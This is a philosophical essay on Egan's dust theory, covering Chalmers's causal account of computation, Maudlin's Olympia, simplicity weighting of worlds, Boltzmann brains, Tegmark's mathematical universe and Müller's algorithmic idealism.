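In the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), Chalmers applies this account to the dust theory. He groups Egan with Putnam and Searle as people who think you can find any computation anywhere. In his view, the dust cannot support minds or worlds because it lacks patterns of cause and effect that determine what would have happened if something had been different. An ordinary simulation has these patterns, since a computer's circuits affect one another in the same way as the things they simulate. If he is right, Durham's virtual city existed only for the minute or two it ran on real hardware.

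Chalmers says he exchanged several emails with Egan, who argued for his own theory of causation that "went another way". Chalmers doesn't describe the theory, but Egan's published view is that causality is only correlation.

Causation matters so much to Chalmers because a pattern alone is very easy to find. His lecture *Structuralism and the Limits of Skepticism* connects the rock to a problem that Newman raised in 1928. If a description of the world mentions only logical structure, any world with the right number of objects fits it, because we can always choose relations among the objects that produce the structure. Likewise, if the dust contains Paul's pattern under some mapping, that means little more than that the dust has enough grains.

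Chalmers's definition requires each state to lead to the right successor whenever it occurs, but in the dust a state leads to every successor or to none. A defender of the dust could answer that it also contains the missing transitions. Somewhere in it Paul hears a different voice and responds, so every "would have" is an actual event elsewhere. But the dust also contains Paul hearing that voice and then turning into something unrelated, so the right successor doesn't follow every time the state occurs.

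### Machinery that never moves

Chalmers's answer depends on transitions that never happen, and several philosophers doubt that these could affect what someone feels now. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, starts from the principle that an experience depends only on the physical activity at the time. On this principle, placing an inert object next to a brain can't create or remove a toothache if the two never interact.

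Maudlin then imagines a computer called Klara running a program that is supposed to produce some experience, and designs a second machine, Olympia, that only replays Klara's run. Valerie Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* describes the apparatus as a hose that moves along a series of water tanks, filling empty ones and knocking the stoppers out of full ones. Olympia goes through the right states but could not have handled any other input. To fix this, Maudlin adds a spare Klara at every step, ready to take over if the input is different. On the actual run the input never differs, so the spare Klaras stand idle.

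Olympia satisfies the counterfactual condition only when the spares are connected, but the water moves in the same way whether they are or not. A computationalist must therefore say either that connecting idle machinery produces an experience or that the hose and tanks alone were enough, in which case an almost trivial process can be conscious. Maudlin concludes that no acceptable computational theory of consciousness is possible. Hardcastle replies that he confuses an algorithm with the computations that carry it out.

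*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) reaches a similar conclusion by small steps. Robot R1 runs a program of the kind Chalmers favours and looks at a red square for a fixed period. Robot R2 produces the same sequence of states through Putnam's mapping, using a device as simple as a car's milometer. Suppose R1 sees red. Engineers go through its program and delete, one by one, the branches this run never takes. Eventually R1 can follow only one path, like R2. If R2 sees nothing, then R1's experience must have disappeared at some point during the deletions, even though none of them removed anything the robot was using.

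Chalmers objected that R2 does not respond to its input and is only a clockwork toy. Bishop replied that if R1's camera breaks and its image memory sticks on the red square, R1 also stops responding to what is in front of it, but its program runs as before, so its experience should be unchanged. This reply misses Chalmers's point, because R1's program would still respond if the numbers in the memory changed. Chalmers had already said the same about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brains would still respond to stimulation of the visual cortex.

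Bishop's argument also has a gap. After all the deletions, R1 still has thousands of parts that cause changes in one another in a particular way during the run, which a milometer does not. One could agree that the unused branches were irrelevant and still think the remaining interactions are essential. So even if Bishop is right about counterfactuals, his argument reaches only a robot with a single path, and extending it to a rock takes a further argument.

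Maudlin's case is harder to answer. Chalmers says in a footnote to his 1996 paper that it needs a full treatment of its own. Perhaps the best reply is that a connected pipe is a fact about the present even if no water flows through it, just as a glass is fragile now even if nobody ever drops it. A computationalist can say that experience depends on how a system is built as well as on what it is doing. That is consistent, but it doesn't explain why an unused pipe should affect whether the system feels a toothache. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to conscious machines, still treats the problem as unsolved and describes computation as "counterfactually loaded, while consciousness seems not to be".

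Mitra (2018), in *Entangled states considered as physical representations of classical algorithms*, tries to remove the mystery by making the alternatives real. He assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which all possible outcomes of a quantum process occur. He argues that one experience is compatible with an enormous number of detailed brain states, all present together and each linked to its own record in the environment. Together they work like a table of what the program does with different inputs, so the "would haves" physically exist at that moment. He concedes that the table is incomplete, because it includes only states that fit what the person is aware of. A rock also leaves records in its environment, so it is unclear why it should not have such a table under some mapping.

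### How free can a mapping be?

Other critics think Chalmers's stricter definition does not exclude enough. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs also have trivial implementations, much like those Chalmers introduced these automata to avoid. This would weaken one of Chalmers's two accounts of the paralysed person, in which the person's brain implements a combinatorial-state automaton without inputs. He could still rely on the other, which counts stimulation of the visual cortex as an input.

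Research on artificial neural networks raises a more general challenge. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if there are no limits on how the network's states are mapped to the algorithm's. Unlike Putnam's rock, the network would still behave as the algorithm requires if someone changed one of its states. So requiring causation and counterfactuals may not be enough, and the mapping itself must have limits.

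Chalmers's rule that each part must have its own region is one such limit. He noticed in 1996 that without it, his demanding definition becomes equivalent to the weak one, because an arbitrary mapping could spread every "part" over the whole system. But he also worried that the rule was too strict, since ordinary computers move data around as they run. There is still no agreed limit that admits all real computers and excludes all the tricks.

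*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends computationalism along Chalmers's lines. It concedes that Putnam's argument succeeds against any view on which labelling a system's states is enough to make it compute. A rock's states can be labelled as the states of a mind, but if someone changed one of them, the others would not change as a mind's would.

Bishop and Nasuto think no repair of this kind will work, because the choice of labels always depends on an observer. They cite an argument by Spencer and colleagues about a logic gate that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high voltage stands for 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage stands for 0, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the gate determines which function it computes. Bishop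 and Nasuto conclude that consciousness depends on metabolism, the self-maintaining chemistry of living things, and that a theory that doesn't distinguish people from rocks doesn't explain consciousness.

Chalmers accepts that a physical system can fit more than one description, as the gate does. But the gate's output depends on its inputs in the same way whatever we call the voltages, and both descriptions capture that dependence. In the mapping version of the dust theory, the grains do not affect one another, so the whole pattern would have to come from the labels.

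## The orderly world: what should an observer made of dust expect to see?

Chalmers objects that the dust has too little structure to contain a mind, while Egan himself objects that it would contain far too many minds. He argues that if the dust contains every arrangement in which someone has a lasting sense of existing, then the arrangements that surround that person with chaos outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one. Yet our world is much more lawful than our survival requires. He regards this as strong empirical evidence against the pure dust theory.

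"Billions" is an understatement, as a toy example shows. Fix the complete state of one observer and leave 100 bits of her surroundings free. Each bit is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a certain patch of sky is bright. There are 2^100 possible arrangements. Suppose the lawful ones are those in which ten of the bits determine the other ninety by some rule. Only 2^10, or 1,024, arrangements qualify. If all arrangements count equally, her chance of seeing order is

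2^10 / 2^100 = 2^-90,

or about 8 in 10^28. Allowing a thousand different rules raises this only to about 8 in 10^25, and adding more surroundings lowers it again.

Odds like these outweigh almost any prior confidence in the dust theory. An observer who starts out a million times more confident in the dust than in a single lawful universe should, after seeing order around her, think the dust theory false by more than 10^21 to one. Adding a lawful universe alongside the dust doesn't help. She would then have one life among stars and planets and vastly more lives in the dust, so she should still expect chaos at any moment.

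The weak point in Egan's objection is the assumption that all arrangements count equally. If there are infinitely many, saying that one kind outnumbers another may have no definite meaning. The cosmologist Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, points out that half of all whole numbers are even if you list them as 1, 2, 3, 4, but that the share approaches 100% if you list them alphabetically, as 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on. Egan's objection therefore needs a weighting, a rule for how much each possible world or observer counts. A dust theorist could refuse to adopt one, but then the theory makes no predictions.

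### Who would be there to ask?

Some people answer Egan by appealing to observer selection. They say people write and debate novels about dust only in an orderly world, so anyone who wonders why the world is orderly was bound to find that it is.

The toy count already includes the condition that we exist, as it should, because the observer is present in all 2^100 arrangements, with the same memories and the same beliefs about dust. She could wonder about order in a normal room while static filled the window, and her survival doesn't require distant galaxies to obey the same laws as her room. Taking the order itself for granted would remove the problem, but it would also protect any theory from any evidence. For example, someone could defend a theory that predicted a green sky by saying that only people under a blue sky ask why it is blue.

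Moravec gives a better version of the reply. He says that our biochemistry would fail if the constants of physics varied, and that the laws must have held for a long time for evolution to produce us. This makes sense in a universe where observers have to evolve, but in the dust they don't have to, because some arrangement of it contains a finished brain with no evolutionary history.

Moravec himself doesn't think survival explains everything. Virtual worlds can include teleportation, and a program could reproduce someone's psychology without simulating the underlying physics, so he thinks minds like ours could exist in many worlds that break our physical laws. He asks why we seem so firmly tied to them.

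### Weighing worlds by their length

He answers that although we exist in many possible universes, we should expect to find ourselves in the simplest of them. Similarly, he writes, we are more likely to come across the number 5 than the number 53783425456, because more digits have to be right to get the longer number.

Algorithmic information theory, which studies how briefly a program can describe something, makes this idea precise. If the shortest description of a world has L bits, the world gets the weight

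w = 2^-L,

which is the chance that L tosses of a fair coin would spell out that description. As the physicist Müller (2025) explains in *Algorithmic idealism*, a string produced by coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. A string of a million zeros, by contrast, needs only a short instruction to print zeros and about twenty bits to say how many.

Suppose a lawful world can produce our observer from a description of 1,000 bits, because its laws and starting conditions generate her along with everything else. A chaotic world has no such laws and must spell her out directly, which takes 5,000 bits. It then needs n more bits for its surroundings, so it weighs 2^-(5000+n). There are 2^n such worlds, and

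2^n × 2^-(5000+n) = 2^-5000.

However many chaotic worlds there are, their combined weight is only 2^-5000. The lawful world has a weight of 2^-1000, which is 2^4000 times as much, or roughly a 1 followed by 1,204 zeros. Weighting the worlds this way reverses the result Egan got by counting them.

The 1,000 bits must include directions for finding the observer, as Müller notes. Without those directions, the dust would easily count as simpler, since "all possible arrangements" is one of the shortest descriptions there is. Likewise, a short phrase can define the whole of Moravec's library, but it doesn't identify any one book in it.

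Moravec also applies his rule to death. He thinks physical laws stay the same while your body works because that is the simplest way for your consciousness to continue. After death, he thinks, you will find yourself in the next simplest world that can contain you, though he can't guess what it is like. Durham would welcome this reasoning, because it favours a simple continuation for a deleted Copy over a chaotic one.

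### What entitles a dust theorist to this weighting?

The formula assumes that something like a random program generates worlds, but the dust consists of random events, and nobody has suggested that these events first encode a program and then run it. Moravec's example of the two numbers has the same problem. Eleven random digits are as likely to be 00000000005 as 53783425456. Small numbers are common in daily life because of how people use numbers, which gives no reason to expect simple worlds to be common in the dust.

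The comparison also depends on the choice of programming language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of every shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translation program. Specialists usually ignore this amount because it matters less as the things they describe get longer. But it has no upper limit across all possible languages, so a sufficiently contrived language could eliminate the lawful world's lead of 4,000 bits. *The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) gives the extreme case, in which even the string "0" specifies every possible universe, given a suitable decoding language.

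This is especially awkward for the mapping version, which treats every decoding as equally good and so counts rocks as containing minds. A dust theorist who accepts this cannot consistently insist on a plain language when weighing those minds. If the theorist does insist, the mapping becomes part of the description. The table needed to decode Paul from a rock is about as long as his whole history, so the Paul in the rock gets almost no weight compared with a Paul whom a short program generates. The weighting then avoids the prediction of chaos, but it also makes the dust irrelevant, because what an observer should expect depends on short programs, whether or not there is any dust.

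### Brains that form by chance

Cosmologists face a similar problem. Matter in equilibrium still fluctuates, and if the universe lasts long enough, particles will occasionally by chance form a brain with false memories, known as a Boltzmann brain. In some cosmological models, these vastly outnumber brains that evolved on planets. If you are equally likely to be any brain in your present state, then in such a model you should conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain and expect to see intense radiation shortly, if you survive that long.

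The physicist Sean Carroll calls the conclusion that we are probably Boltzmann brains "cognitively unstable". The evidence for a cosmological model that implies this comes from telescopes and laboratories, but a Boltzmann brain has never had contact with either, so anyone who accepts the conclusion loses their reason for accepting the model. Chalmers infers that we can know we are not Boltzmann brains. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts that the argument restores our original confidence. He points out that if Boltzmann brains are likely, many minds are wrongly reassuring themselves with Carroll's reasoning.

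The large-universe version of the dust theory is unstable in the same way, because its evidence for a vast universe also comes from astronomy. The mapping version argues from computationalism instead, but following an argument takes time and so relies on memory. Godfrey-Smith observes that if you seriously doubt your memories, you are left with perhaps half a second of impressions, and you can't be sure that you remembered to carry a digit in a calculation. An observer made of dust may only seem to remember having followed Paul's reasoning. This makes the theory hard to believe on the strength of an argument, though it doesn't show that the theory is false.

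Unlike a Boltzmann brain, a mind made of dust needs no fluctuation. Its particles never have to come together, so the theory doesn't depend on how long the universe lasts. A cosmologist could get rid of Boltzmann brains by discovering that the universe will change before many of them form, but no such discovery would get rid of minds that exist under a mapping. Physicists can also estimate how often a fluctuation of a given size occurs, while the dust theory gives no rates.

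### Every mathematical structure

Tegmark's theory is the best-known relative of the dust theory in physics. He proposes that every mathematical structure exists physically and that our universe is one of them. He cites *Permutation City* in 2003, but while discussing quantum mechanics. There he considers the possibility that all snapshots of the universe exist at every instant and that the passage of time is purely subjective, an idea he says the novel explores.

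Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, comes closer still to Egan. He argues that a computer simulating our universe would only have to specify its history, not compute it step by step. It could store the whole history as four-dimensional data, and the inhabitants should feel just as real. One of his reasons is that a simulation's running speed doesn't affect how fast time seems to pass inside it. Another is that in general relativity there is usually no single universal time for the computer's steps to match.

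Tegmark does not accept that just anything counts as a universe. A mathematical structure consists of abstract entities with precisely defined relations between them, and he says we can imagine many things that don't meet this definition. He adds that a set of n entities with no relations is really n separate structures of one entity each. By that standard, a cloud of unrelated grains is many trivial universes, none of which contains Paul. Paul's structure would still exist, but its existence would not depend on the cloud.

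Tegmark answers the worry about chaos by arguing that order is normal among mathematical structures. He says that symmetry tends to be present by default and mathematicians have to add complicated axioms to remove it, so we shouldn't expect life to be "a disordered mess". This argument works if we count structures by their axioms, but if we count every irregular table of relations as a separate structure, the vast majority are again irregular. Tegmark acknowledges that nobody has found the right way to count. He suggests that perhaps only computable structures exist, which he thinks would make the problem less severe.

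In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers worries that Tegmark's view makes physics trivially true. As in Newman's problem, we can always find entities with the right structure, whether in the dust or in pure mathematics. Chalmers would add his requirement of cause and effect. Tegmark can answer that all these structures exist but that we can learn from observation which kind we live in. This makes physics informative again, but we would still need a weighting to work out what we should expect to observe next.

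### Patterns without a world

Müller treats the weighting as a law of nature. In his theory, algorithmic idealism, you are at each moment an abstract pattern that is not located in any world. This pattern, your *self state*, includes your memories and much that you are not conscious of. If you are in self state x now, your chance of being in self state y next is the probability that an ideal method of induction would give y, based on x.

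In the simplest version, a self state is a string of bits, and each step adds a 0 or a 1. The more likely bit is, roughly, the one that makes the longer string easier to compress, so a long run of 1s will probably continue with another 1. Müller proves that your experiences have at least a 2^-K chance of matching any given computable world in the long run, where K is the length of the shortest program that generates that world's probabilities. Simple worlds are therefore the most likely, and you can expect to seem to live in one.

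Müller argues that you are not secretly one of the brains that share your self state, just as the number five is not secretly the fingers of your left hand rather than your right. Your memories describe an orderly planet, so induction predicts that the order will continue, however many Boltzmann brains there are. He also concludes that shutting down a sealed simulation leaves its inhabitants essentially unaffected, and he notes the parallel with *Permutation City*.

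Müller postulates his law without deriving it from anything, which answers the question of entitlement more clearly than a dust theorist can. But only the law connects these states, and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen doubts that states connected in this way alone can belong to a continuing person. McQueen and Müller debate this in *Realism about the external world* (2026).

McQueen presents a dilemma about what a self is. If it is something extra that jumps from one state to the next, then when surgeons divide a brain and each half lives on in its own body, the self must jump into one half and leave the other empty, with no way to tell which. If a self is only a bundle of connected states, the problem is what connects them. Ordinary bundles depend on continuity in space and time, which Müller's states lack. The contents of the states can't connect them instead, because there are states in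 which you read the next sentence, reread this one, or put the page down. Defining a self as the most likely sequence of states also fails, because then nothing unlikely could happen to anyone.

Müller replies that his theory does not need selves. If someone is repeatedly duplicated until there are 2^n successors, all of them are conscious, and the theory gives the chance of becoming each one. He treats "what will happen to me next?" as a basic question that needs no account of "me". He compares this to the way physicists use quantum probabilities without agreeing on what they mean.

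The comparison with quantum probabilities is weaker than it looks. We trust quantum probabilities because anyone can check them with repeated experiments, but no outsider can check which successor you became. Müller concedes this and agrees that he must explain his probabilities further. The dust theory is worse off because its states are just as unconnected and it has no law governing which comes next.

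McQueen also argues that a Boltzmann brain's self state might contain unconscious traces of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable. Müller answers that almost no Boltzmann brains have such traces, since a chance fluctuation is nearly independent of its surroundings. But he accepts that people know only part of their own self state, and that his theory does not yet cover how they should reason from that part.

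### Are we simulated, or only dust?

According to the simulation argument, advanced civilizations may run so many simulated minds that these outnumber all others, in which case we are probably simulated ourselves. Godfrey-Smith reports that Chalmers gives scenarios like this a probability of about 25%.

Minds in the dust would upset the calculation that you are probably simulated. If there are 999 simulated minds like yours for every unsimulated one, counting each mind equally makes you 99.9% likely to be simulated. But if the dust contains another trillion duplicates, your chance of being one of the 1,000 minds in a brain or a computer falls to about one in a billion, and building more computers barely changes it. The theory also doesn't limit the number of duplicates to a trillion. Most of them should be about to see chaos, however, so anyone who keeps counting this way faces Egan's objection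 again.

Weighting by simplicity doesn't restore the argument, because running a program a thousand times doesn't make it shorter. Müller accepts that simulated minds are possible but denies that you can infer anything about your own case from how many there are. He sees no difference between living in a basic reality and living in a perfect, sealed simulation of one. There would be a difference if the outside world interfered, for example if the Moon vanished and a laughing creature appeared in its place to announce that it had made us. Induction from your present state makes such interference unlikely, however many simulations of this kind there are.

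Godfrey-Smith objects instead that if you suspect you are in a simulation, you should also suspect that its makers invented your memories, including everything you believe about what advanced civilizations would want to simulate. He argues that if Carroll's reasoning lets us dismiss Boltzmann brains, it should let us dismiss the simulation argument too.

Chalmers can leave the dust out when counting observers because, on his view, it runs no computations that could support a mind. Only brains and real computers matter. A believer in the dust theory has to include the dust, and so can't infer from the number of simulations that we are probably in one.
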